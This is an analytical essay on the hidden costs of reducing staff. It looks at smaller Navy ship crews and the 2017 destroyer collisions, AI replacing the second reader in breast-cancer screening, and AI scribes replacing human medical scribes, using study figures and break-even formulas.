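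The Navy also planned three crews for every two ships, partly because each sailor was so important that trained replacements had to be ready. It therefore had to pay 60 core sailors per ship to keep 40 on board. Even with this help, the crews had too much preventive maintenance to do, and both of the first ships were already corroding. Vice Admiral Kevin McCoy's solution was to move more of the work ashore and automate some of it. The Navy would have saved on sailors' pay but spent more on support staff and technology.

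The Navy later enlarged the core crew to 50, and in 2016 it decided to give each ship two crews of about 70. That meant paying about 140 sailors per ship, though each crew of 70 included specialists whom the Navy had previously counted separately. In GAO's 2017 interview *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews*, Pendleton said that crews tend to grow as the Navy gains experience with a new type of ship. Savings estimates made at the design stage are therefore likely to be too high.

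### Working hours and the 2017 collisions

In 2014 the Navy found that sailors at sea were on duty for 108 hours a week, including 90 hours of productive work. Its planning standard was 81 hours on duty, including 70 of productive work. On a destroyer with 240 enlisted sailors, an extra 20 hours of work each would add up to 4,800 hours a week. That is the work of 69 sailors at 70 hours each, more than the 50 posts the average destroyer had lost.

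Navy Secretary Richard Spencer dismissed the 108-hour figure because sailors had reported their own hours and, he thought, had counted meals as work, according to *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017). But even without an hour and a half a day for meals, the total would be 97.5 hours, well over the allotted 81. Sailors receive no overtime pay, so this burden on the remaining crew (B in the net-saving formula) did not appear in the Navy's accounts.

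In the summer of 2017, the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents, and 17 sailors died. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) concludes that crew shortages contributed. Poor training probably contributed too. Both destroyers were based in Japan, where ships' schedules left no dedicated time for training. By June 2017, 37 percent of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired, according to Pendleton.

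At the invented pay rate above, removing posts from 60 destroyers would save $300 million a year. If the deaths and damage from the two 2017 collisions cost $1 billion, also an assumed figure, they would cancel a little over three years of that saving, even if the smaller crews had been the only cause. The maintenance increase of $9.3 million per destroyer is about $560 million a year across the 60 ships. Ordinary upkeep therefore probably reduced the saving more than rare accidents did, unlike in aviation.

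Fatigue remained common after the collisions. GAO estimated from a 2020 survey that 14 percent of officers had slept the recommended seven or more hours a day on their most recent deployment, while 67 percent had slept five hours or less. Navy data show that long periods without sleep can impair sailors as much as being drunk. The Navy ordered its ships to follow fatigue guidelines in December 2020, but GAO found that the Navy lacked good information on how tired its crews were and why.

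### What the Navy reversed

Balisle's panel recommended 4,496 more posts at sea and 2,028 ashore. It wanted ships to have 110 percent of their basic crew, because illness, training and other absences kept about 8 percent of sailors away at any time. In January 2011 the Navy's second-highest officer, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, said it had "taken too much risk in things like optimal manning", as reported in Armed Forces Journal's *Head count* (2011). For 2012 the Navy planned to add 200 sailors and 385 civilians to its regional maintenance centers, according to a 2011 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. The Navy also brought back some classroom training.

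Navy Times' *Overworked Navy ships still don't have enough sailors* (2017) reported that the Navy had kept the 70-hour week that helped justify the smaller crews. The Navy agreed to review that standard after the 2017 audit. It completed a new study of work at sea in 2018 and changed its planning rules in January 2019, adding a requirement to count work done in port. According to GAO, the new calculations added 32 people to the required crew of a destroyer and 23 to that of an amphibious transport dock, which carries marines and landing craft.

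Navy Matters (2022), a critical blog quoting USNI News, reports that the Navy added 23,800 posts at sea after the collisions but still had 5,000 to 6,000 unfilled out of 145,000. The shortage of crew on surface ships grew from 8 percent in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020, according to Military Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021). Such a gap can also widen when the Navy sets a more realistic requirement. A ship that needs 320 people and has 294 is 8 percent short, but if the Navy decides that it needs 352, the same crew is 16 percent short.

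The Navy had often compared its crew sizes with the number of posts it could afford rather than the number its own studies called for, which made the shortage look smaller. The 2024 audit found that the Navy's crew data were still unreliable. The Navy counted junior sailors as filling senior posts, so its figures could overstate the skills on board.

Another audit that year, by GAO, found that 63 percent of ships' executive officers (the second-in-command) had moderate to extreme difficulty completing repairs at sea with the sailors assigned to them. One sailor told the auditors that the most capable maintainers get tired of covering for others and leave for better-paid civilian jobs doing the same work, Navy Times reported. Each departure leaves more work for a less experienced crew. GAO's later report *Navy Ships* still describes a persistent lack of qualified maintenance staff and continually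 postponed maintenance.

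## Breast screening: AI in place of the second reader

Some of the work that the Navy cut from its crews moved to workshops ashore. Similarly, when AI replaces one of the two people who read a mammogram, extra reviews by other readers offset part of the saved work. In this case, though, researchers have counted those reviews scan by scan.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offers women a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years from age 50 until they turn 71. Two people read each scan, which is called double reading. The readers include radiologists and specially trained radiographers. Each decides whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for more images and sometimes a biopsy. When the two disagree, another reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. Some centers send every suggested recall to arbitration, even when both readers agree.

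Most recalls are false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five NHS services that recalled about 40 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about 8. Other women get a clear result, then notice a lump before their next appointment that turns out to be cancer. Some of these interval cancers were too small to see at the time of the scan, and readers missed others.

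The rate of interval cancers is a better test of a new reading method than the number of cancers found at screening. A method that finds more cancers may be finding tumors that would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis. If interval cancers also become rarer, at least some of the additional cancers found would have caused harm.

The NHS wants to save readers' time more than to cut posts. Hill and Roadevin (2026) report in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* that Britain has 29 percent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. In the net-saving formula, W is therefore mostly the value of the other work readers could do in the time saved.

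Screening programs can use AI in three ways:

- **Replacement.** One person reads every scan, the AI acts as the second reader, and arbitrators settle their disagreements.
- **Sorting.** The AI gives each scan a risk score. One person reads the low-risk scans and two people read the others.
- **Additional check.** Two people read every scan as before, and senior readers look again at scans that only the AI found suspicious.

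The additional check removes no work, so it can only pay for itself through better detection.

### What the extra arbitrations cost

Kelly and colleagues, from Google and several NHS hospitals, ran Google's AI on the scans of 115,973 women whom the five services had screened, mostly in 2015 and 2016. They knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They used the original readers' decisions and the AI's to calculate how much work replacing the second reader with the AI would have saved.

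| | Two people | One person and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second reads | 249,916 | 133,943 | −115,973 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +4,668 |
| Total, in reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −92,633 |

The counts include about 9,000 scans that the AI could not process, for example because the woman had breast implants. Those scans still needed two people.

The total treats one arbitration as five reads. The AI saved one read on each of the 115,973 scans it handled, and the 4,668 extra arbitrations cost 23,340 reads. That leaves 92,633, or 32 percent of the original reading time. In general,

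reads saved per scan = 1 − k × a,

where k is the cost of one arbitration in reads and a is the number of extra arbitrations per scan. Here k is 5 and a is about 0.04, so each scan saves 0.8 of a read. The saving would vanish if extra arbitrations reached one scan in five, or if each arbitration cost about 25 reads.

The value of k comes from a British study published in 2005, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and an ordinary read took 25. It may not suit every center. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Aberdeen an arbitration takes 60 to 120 seconds and a read 30 to 60, which puts k at about 2 for a single arbitrator. If two people each spend 132 seconds on a case and a read takes 25, k is about 10. The table applies these values to the counts above.

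| Cost of one arbitration, in reads | Reads saved | Share of reading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106,637 | 40% |
| 5 | 92,633 | 32% |
| 10 | 69,293 | 21% |
| 25 | None | None |

Pay matters as well as time, because some centers let radiographers read scans but not arbitrate. Hill and Roadevin use average salaries of £113,962 for radiologists and £45,600 for radiographers. Suppose radiographers would have done all the saved reads and radiologists do all the extra arbitrations. If both work the same hours, an arbitration that takes as long as five reads costs as much as 12.5 radiographer reads, and the saving falls from 0.8 to 0.5 of a read per scan. If each arbitration needs two radiologists, it costs as much as 25 radiographer reads and the saving is gone. Few centers divide the work this sharply, but one that did could halve its reading and save no money.

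Hill and Roadevin price a read at £25.11 and the AI at £5.91 per scan, which is £2.02 for the license and £3.89 for computing, staff time and oversight. At those prices, replacement saves about £20 of reading per scan, or about £14 after paying for the AI. At a Swedish hospital, a read costs €2.7 and the license €1.9 per scan, according to Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. The same calculation gives a saving of about €0.26 per scan. Replacement saves money on reading only if the software costs less than 80 percent of a read, and the Swedish license alone costs 70 percent.

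### Too many recalls on newer machines

In the winter of 2023–24, Kelly and colleagues connected the AI to two London screening services with 12 sites in total. It processed the scans of 9,266 women without affecting their care, so the researchers could see how often it would have recommended a recall. They wanted its recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. After about two weeks the rate was far higher, and they reset the AI's threshold for recommending a recall.

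| | AI, at first | First reader | AI, after reset | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

Resetting the threshold brought only one service to the target. The researchers had set the original threshold using scans about eight years old. Since then, the services had introduced newer X-ray machines and the human readers had become more selective. The difference between machines was already visible in the older scans, where the AI recommended recall for 10.9 percent of women scanned on one newer machine and 6.3 percent on its predecessor.

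Even the first threshold would probably not have eliminated the saving in reading time. If the AI and the first reader at service 2 had never flagged the same woman, 17.6 percent of scans would have gone to arbitration, which is below the break-even point of 20 percent. But ten extra arbitrations per 100 scans would use up half the saved reads.

The results also suggest that T, the cost of technology and changeover, is larger. Someone has to monitor the AI's recall rate after it goes into service, but the weekly figures varied so much that a real change would be hard to spot. Eight of nine NHS services that the researchers interviewed still used paper to pass a case from one reader to the next. The national screening software could not record an AI's decision automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give.

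### Correct alarms that arbitrators overruled

Replacement seemed to improve detection as well. Kelly and colleagues calculated that one person and the AI would have found 231 cancers that two people missed, and missed 40 that two people found. At centers that arbitrate every recall, detection rose from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.7 percent. But the researchers could model only which cancers would reach arbitration or a clinic, not whether arbitrators would have agreed with the AI.

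*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real arbitrators. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 of an initial 50,000 women from two of the same services. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made the 8,732 arbitration decisions that the two arrangements required. The table gives the share of cancers flagged before arbitration and still recalled after it.

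| When doctors originally found the cancer | Two people: before → after | One person and AI: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Before arbitration, one person and the AI flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that doctors had originally found later as two people did. After arbitration, most of that advantage disappeared. The final detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 without it, and chance could easily explain the difference. Recalls fell slightly, from 4.2 to 3.9 percent.

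The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI alarms, 80 of them for cancers that doctors had originally found only later. They often had good reason to doubt the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the tumor's position, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its alarm was correct only in that the woman had cancer. In another 20, it had marked the tumor but also harmless areas. For three-quarters of the 93 women, the arbitrators could compare the new scan with earlier ones, which the AI could not do. The AI drew boxes on the image without a score or an explanation, and most of the readers said afterward that they only "somewhat trusted" it.

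Accepting every alarm would have been a poor solution. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Had they accepted all of its alarms, they would have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each additional cancer found, compared with about four healthy women for each one with cancer among those recalled under the AI arrangement. Only one arbitration in 15 involved a cancer, so the arbitrators were searching for rare cases among many false alarms. A count of reads does not measure how tiring that work is.

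Arbitrations rose by 142 percent at a center that arbitrates only disagreements, but by 22 percent at a center that already arbitrates every recall. Warren and colleagues report savings in reading time of 36 and 44 percent, but if an arbitration takes as long as five reads, their counts imply a saving of about a third at each center, close to that in the larger study.

### Eleven more cancers in Aberdeen

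The GEMINI study, by de Vries and colleagues, used AI as an additional check during live screening. Between February and October 2023, two people in Aberdeen read every scan. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan. The AI assessed 10,889 women and prompted 1,345 of these reviews, which led to 55 recalls and found 11 more cancers.

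The usual readers had found 106 cancers, so detection rose by 10.4 percent. The number of reads rose by 6 percent and recalls by 11.3 percent. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds, often because an earlier scan showed that the suspicious area had not changed. At Hill and Roadevin's prices, counting each review as one read, the software and reviews cost about £8,900 per additional cancer, excluding any tests on the women recalled. With two reviewers, the figure would be about £12,000.

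Readers in ordinary arbitration had already decided against recall for four of the 11 cancers. In London, by contrast, arbitrators often dismissed the AI's correct alarms. The results differ possibly because the Aberdeen reviewers were told to recall women even for subtle changes. Nobody yet knows how many of the 11 cancers would have become dangerous. Four of the 11 were non-invasive, and the three-year follow-up for interval cancers has not finished.

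The researchers also simulated ways to save work while keeping the additional review. In their main version, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first that no recall is needed. The number of reads falls by 31 percent if one person does each additional review, 25 percent if two do, and 19 percent if three do.

A software fault kept 29 percent of scans from reaching the AI, but two people were still reading every scan. If the AI had replaced the second reader, the center would have had to find people to read those scans at short notice or delay the results. The AI also excluded about 10 percent of the scans it received. A center therefore cannot release all of its second readers, just as an airline that uses ground operators needs to keep some on standby.

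Second readers may also protect patients from a colleague's inexperience. The Aberdeen center pairs new readers with people who have at least three years' experience. If AI took the experienced partner's place, a beginner would be the only person to look at many scans.

### Sorting scans in Sweden

The largest completed randomized trial, Sweden's MASAI, used AI scores to determine how many radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks on scans scored 8 or more.

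Sorting reduced the number of readings by 44 percent in an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women. Arbitration barely changed, at 4.0 percent of scans with AI and 3.9 percent without, according to Lyth and colleagues, who used the trial's figures. With replacement, every disagreement between the AI and the first reader goes to arbitration. A sorting AI mainly decides how many people read a scan, so its mistakes cause fewer disputes. So in the formula, a is close to zero and the value of k hardly matters.

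*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12 percent fewer, but the uncertainty ranges from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had set out to rule out a rise of 20 percent or more, and narrowly did. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

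This is stronger evidence than any of the British studies provide, because the researchers assigned women at random, the AI affected their actual care, and the follow-up shows what screening missed. But it is one trial of one AI system. Sweden also screens women every two years and Britain every three, so in Britain a cancer that the AI scored as low-risk and a single reader missed would have an extra year to grow.

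Results elsewhere also favor sorting. In Denmark's Capital Region, which uses AI routinely, reading workload fell by 33.5 percent and recalls by 20.5 percent, while detection rose by about one cancer per 1,000 women, according to de Vries and colleagues. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière pooled 13 studies covering about a million scans, most of them simulations. Sorting cut first reads by 44 to 70 percent and recalls by 11 percent without reducing detection. Replacement also maintained detection, but its effect on recalls varied widely, and Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacement "may simply shift effort to arbitration". The NHS counts suggest a smaller shift, since the extra arbitrations used up only a fifth of the saved reads.

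### Why the cost models disagree

Economists have modeled how AI would change costs over women's lifetimes. Hill and Roadevin modeled the British program, and Lyth and colleagues the Swedish one. Abella's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?* reports results from a model for Singapore. An American model by Andersen, Kunst and Richman appears in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. The table gives the change in cost per woman compared with each country's usual way of reading mammograms.

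| Model | What the AI does | Change in cost per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2026 | Replaces one of two readers | −£31 |
| Britain, 2026 | Replaces both readers | −£160 |
| Britain, 2026 | Adds a check to two readers | +£73 |
| Sweden, 2025 | Sorts scans | −€59 |
| Singapore, 2026 | Replaces one of two readers | −32 Singapore dollars |
| Singapore, 2026 | Replaces both readers | +135 Singapore dollars |
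| United States, 2026 | Assists the only reader | Higher |

Part of the disagreement is about the price of a reader's time. The British price of £25.11 per read is about nine times the Swedish price of €2.7, before converting currencies. Assuming a radiologist on £113,962 a year works 1,600 hours, £25.11 pays for about 21 minutes, but a read usually takes a minute or two at most. The British figure also covers radiographers, temporary staff and some arbitration, while Lyth and colleagues admit that their Swedish figure omits readers' other duties. The true cost per read probably lies between the two prices, and the true saving between the savings they imply.

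In the Swedish model, AI saves €20,703 on reading over the lifetimes of 1,000 women but costs €20,840 in license fees, so it saves nothing on screening itself. The model assumes that two people still read about 30 percent of the scans, as at the hospital in Linköping. If two people read only the scans with a score of 10, as in MASAI, screening becomes €5,394 cheaper.

Almost all of the Swedish saving comes from cheaper treatment, because the model assumes that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have become an interval cancer. This roughly halves the number of interval cancers in the model. In MASAI's final results, published six months later, there were 12 percent fewer interval cancers, and the data were also consistent with no change. If the saving on treatment shrank in proportion, it would fall from about €60 to about €15 per woman, which would still outweigh the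 slightly higher cost of screening.

A small change in recalls can outweigh the savings on reading. In the Swedish model a recall costs €371, so one additional recall per 1,000 scans adds 37 cents per scan, more than the 26 cents saved by replacing the second reader in the calculation above. In the London arbitration study, recalls fell by three per 1,000, which at that price would save about €1.10 per scan if the fall were real. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* likewise finds that the AI's ability to clear healthy women affects the result more than any other factor.

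False alarms also explain why replacing both readers looks cheap in Britain and expensive in Singapore. In the Singapore model, an AI working alone produces 4,097 false alarms, compared with 1,761 for two people. The British model uses accuracy figures from a Swedish trial of a different AI. Whether AI alone saves money therefore depends on the system and the threshold. Its effect on health is also uncertain. In the British model, AI alone adds 0.00009 quality-adjusted life years per woman (one is equivalent to a year in full health), but the range includes a loss about eight times as large.

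Even replacing one reader gives a British woman only about an extra hour and 40 minutes of full health on average, so the case for it in that model is almost entirely financial. Hill and Roadevin also assume that the AI causes no more overdiagnosis than human readers do, which nobody has yet tested over a woman's lifetime.

### Countries that already use one reader

In the United States, one person reads each mammogram. Women have scans every year, and most have tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. There is no second reader to remove, so W is zero and AI adds cost unless it takes over some of the single reader's work.

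Andersen, Kunst and Richman found that AI would reduce missed cancers by 2.1 and false alarms by 49 per 1,000 women, and prevent 0.13 deaths. It would also find 21 percent more non-invasive cancers, many of which would never do harm but are costly to treat. AI would cost $303,279 for each quality-adjusted life year gained, more than American health economists usually consider good value. The British model gives a similar figure, £317,423, for adding AI to two readers. The two models' results are therefore more consistent than the headline results suggest, because in both models adding AI without removing a reader is expensive.

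American clinics may still want AI for better detection. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied a nationwide system in which AI assists the reader and a breast specialist looks again at scans that seem risky. In effect, this gives some American women the second reader that European women already have. Compared with earlier practice, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls from 10.6 to 11.1 percent, according to DeepHealth's *National deployment of AI driven workflow has equitable impact*. DeepHealth sells screening AI, and the women in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result.

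A program with one reader could save work by letting AI clear the lowest-risk scans. Lyth and colleagues modeled this for Sweden, with AI alone reading the scans with scores up to 7 and one person reading the rest. This saved the most on screening, €29,376 per 1,000 women, but the health gain was half that of their main version.

### How much time the NHS could save

The NHS reads about 1.95 million mammograms a year. If replacing the second reader with AI saved the same share of reads across the NHS as in Kelly and colleagues' study, it would save about 1.4 million reads a year. At 25 seconds each, that is about 10,000 hours, or the work of six people at 1,600 hours a year each. At the Swedish hospital's pace of 29 scans an hour, it is the work of about 31 people. Either number would fill only a small part of the 29 percent national shortage of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists'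 *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

The NHS has begun a much larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (The Cancer Letter, 2026). *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), in Ghana's New Statesman newspaper, reports that the £11 million trial will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers. Cambridge was the first of 30 planned sites to start recruiting. A trial this large could measure how many arbitrations AI adds in daily practice and who does them. Since British women wait three years between screenings, the count of interval cancers won't be complete until at least three years after the last woman's scan.

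## Doctors who lose a human scribe and gain an AI one

Unlike a second mammogram reader, who catches errors, a medical scribe mainly saves the doctor time, so the first place to look for any hidden cost of replacing the scribe with AI is the doctor's working day.

American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on notes for every eight hours of patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*). A scribe follows the visit, in the room or over an audio link, and types the note as the doctor works. Scribes usually have no medical license and write under the doctor's direction (Danak, Guetterman and colleagues, 2019, *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters*). Some scribes also find test results and prepare orders for the doctor to sign.

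An AI scribe takes over the writing. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Once the patient agrees, the doctor starts recording on a phone. When the visit ends, the app sends a transcript to Microsoft's cloud, and within minutes the doctor has a draft of the history, examination, results and plan, which the doctor must read, correct and sign. The product did not yet prepare orders, so the doctor or a nurse had to.

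### What human scribes save

Hess, Wallenstein and colleagues (2015) surveyed emergency doctors before and after their practice brought in scribes (*Scribe Impacts on Provider Experience, Operations, and Teaching*). Time spent documenting fell by 36 percent, according to a later review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, though that figure is based on the doctors' own estimates. In an orthopedic clinic, surgeons' documentation time fell further, from 104 minutes per half-day to 25 with a scribe (*Medical Scribes in an Orthopedic Sports Medicine Clinic Improve Productivity*).

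### AI scribes compared with no scribe

Two randomized trials published in 2025 tested AI scribes, mostly on doctors who had been writing their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two products or to neither for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that 66 clinicians in the University of Wisconsin's health system started using a third product in three waves over 24 weeks.

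| Trial | Product | Time on notes | Work exhaustion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Nabla | 9.5% less | 0.23 lower (scale 0 to 4), could be chance |
| UCLA | DAX Copilot | No significant change | 0.32 lower (scale 0 to 4) |
| Wisconsin | Abridge | 22 minutes a day less | 0.44 lower (scale 1 to 5) |

At UCLA, doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, while the comparison group cut theirs by 18 (24x7, a trade magazine). The net gain of 23 seconds is an average over all notes, but doctors used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits. If the whole gain came from those visits, it was about 78 seconds per AI note. The difference was similar in an emergency department, where doctors spent 65 seconds less per visit on notes during their shifts when they used an AI scribe (Ziccarello and Peterson, 2026, *AI-Assisted Documentation in Emergency Medicine*).

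The evidence on evening work is weaker. The Wisconsin clinicians worked half an hour less per day outside normal hours, but the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five academic centers and 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight scheduled hours, but their after-hours work did not change significantly. That study did not assign clinicians at random, and most chose whether to adopt.

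Doctors at UCLA said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, notes scored 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. However, the trial used a language model as the judge, which may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the note. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that the mistakes are hard to detect and could lead to lawsuits. A doctor who trusts a fluent draft is in a similar position to Skitka's students, who used a fallible flying aid.

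The results on exhaustion are fairly consistent, but those on time savings are not. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the studies, and its estimate for documentation time ranged from a large saving to a moderate loss.

### AI scribes compared with human scribes

None of this evidence shows what happens when a doctor replaces a human scribe with an AI one. The Wisconsin trial excluded clinicians who were unwilling to give up their scribes, and only 12 of its 66 clinicians had used a human scribe before. Two studies in emergency departments compared human and AI scribes directly.

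*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department* (Morey, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared 426 visits with an AI scribe and 284 with a human scribe at the Mayo Clinic.

| | Human scribe | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's minutes in the notes, adult patient | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Doctor's minutes in the notes, child | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of the note the doctor wrote, adult patient | 31% | 60% |

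Doctors therefore spent two and a half more minutes per adult patient when they used the AI. Doctors who did not know which kind of scribe had been used rated the AI's notes about the same as the human scribes' notes for adults and slightly lower for children. Only five doctors, all early adopters, took part over two months, so they may have become faster with practice.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (Dutta, 2026) summarizes a much larger study of 198,000 visits at four hospitals. Compared with having no scribe, a human scribe saved the doctor 3.3 minutes per note and an AI scribe saved 1.6. Replacing the human with AI would add about 1.7 minutes per note to the doctor's work. The uncertainty ranges just overlap (2.3 to 4.3 minutes for humans, 0.3 to 2.9 for AI), and Ziccarello and Peterson point out that doctors chose their own kind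 of scribe. Still, human scribes did better than AI scribes in both studies.

Checking is quicker when the case is simple. Ziccarello and Peterson also describe a simulation in which 16 emergency doctors and trainees took 75 seconds to edit an AI note and 125 seconds to dictate their own. They left 69 percent of the AI's sections unchanged. But some doctors at Vanderbilt found the AI drafts repetitive or wrong, especially in the plan, and said that editing them could cancel the saving over a good in-person scribe.

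Unedited AI notes can be poor. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 18 people and 11 AI tools wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits, and the human notes scored higher for all five. For a case of back pain, the scores were 43.8 and 20.3 out of 50 (HealthDay). The people were not professional scribes, and no clinician corrected the AI drafts (The Hospitalist). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller comparison of 18 pairs of notes, found the AI notes slightly better than clinicians' own.

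### Two hospitals that ended scribe contracts

The best evidence that the saving can be real comes from Wisconsin. The number of clinicians there with a virtual scribe, a person who listens remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,500 for each clinician who stopped using one. The AI scribe was available to 556 clinicians, more than twice as many as had ever had a virtual scribe. The health system also planned to use the savings to cut its budget by $2 million.

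But AI subscriptions cost between $99 and more than $600 per doctor per month, according to *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*. That is $0.7 million to $4 million a year for 556 clinicians. If the $4.4 million is a yearly figure and does not already include the software, subscriptions at $600 a month would use up nearly all of it.

At Vanderbilt, the AI software cost more than the scribes it replaced. The hospital had bought access for over 2,400 clinicians, so ending virtual-scribe contracts and using fewer in-person scribes covered only about 40 percent of the cost. It accepted the rest in the hope of reducing burnout and keeping its doctors. After three months, about half of the clinicians with access had tried the AI, and it had contributed to a fifth of visit notes.

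Supporters of AI scribes consider this money well spent, because few hospitals could afford a human scribe for everyone. Vanderbilt surveyed its users, and 22 percent replied. Of those 209 respondents, 91 percent said they would be disappointed to lose the AI, and 57 percent said they were less likely to leave. They estimated that it saved them six minutes per visit, several times what the studies above measured. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians at six health systems fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent in 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. The randomized trials also support a benefit, though a smaller one.

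### What a doctor's hour has to be worth

Replacing a human scribe with AI saves money overall if the doctor's extra time is worth less than the difference in price. The break-even point is

value of a doctor's hour = (H − A) / (v × m / 60),

where H is the yearly cost of the human scribe, A the yearly AI subscription, v the number of visits a year, and m the extra minutes the doctor spends on each visit.

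H is $20,500, assuming that the Wisconsin figure covers one year. Clinicians in that trial saw a median of 50 patients a week, or 2,300 visits in a 46-week year. The values of m come from the two emergency studies, and the last row adds an assumed minute per visit for orders that the human scribe used to prepare.

| Extra minutes per visit | Doctor's extra hours a year | Break-even, AI at $600 a month | Break-even, AI at $99 a month |
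|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 65 | $204 | $296 |
| 2.5 | 96 | $139 | $202 |
| 3.5, including orders | 134 | $99 | $144 |

Suppose a doctor costs $300,000 a year for 2,000 hours, or $150 an hour, an invented figure. The switch then saves money in the first row at either subscription price, in the second row only with the cheap subscription, and in the third row at neither price. If a nurse at $50 an hour took over the orders, the third row's loss of about $800 a year with the cheap subscription would become a gain of about $3,000.

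These results are rough. Emergency visits differ from clinic visits, and if the $4.4 million built up over two years, the break-even point in the second row falls to $32 at the higher price. The hospital's accounts may also show a much better result than the table does, because a salaried doctor who finishes notes at home gets no extra pay. The hospital then keeps the whole $13,300 to $19,300, and the doctor bears B, the burden on whoever remains.

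The calculation favors AI far more strongly for doctors who never had a scribe. By Dutta's figures, a human scribe would save such a doctor 127 hours a year at $162 per hour saved, while AI would save 61 hours at $19 to $117 per hour saved. A hospital might therefore do best to give every doctor AI and keep human scribes for the doctors whose time is most valuable. A hospital can also keep the scribe but change the job. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system that had AI draft the notes and a virtual scribe check and finish them.

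### Where the saved minutes go

Adopters in the five-center study saved 16 minutes on notes but only 13.4 minutes in the electronic record overall, so they spent about a sixth of the time saved on other work in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure what this work was, but suggest that clinicians may have been checking notes, answering patients' messages or following up test results.

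Some of the time saved goes to seeing more patients. Adopters saw 0.49 more visits a week in that study. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.80 more a week at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Neither group had to book extra patients. A clinician with three eight-hour clinic days saves 48 minutes a week, and half of a 30-minute visit would use 15 of those minutes. Patients gain from the extra visits, so society benefits even if the doctor goes home no earlier. Vanderbilt didn't require more visits either, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the tool could change what the hospital expects of all its doctors.

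The AI notes in Dutta's study were longer than the others, so every colleague who later opens the record has more to read. Nobody has measured how much time this adds.

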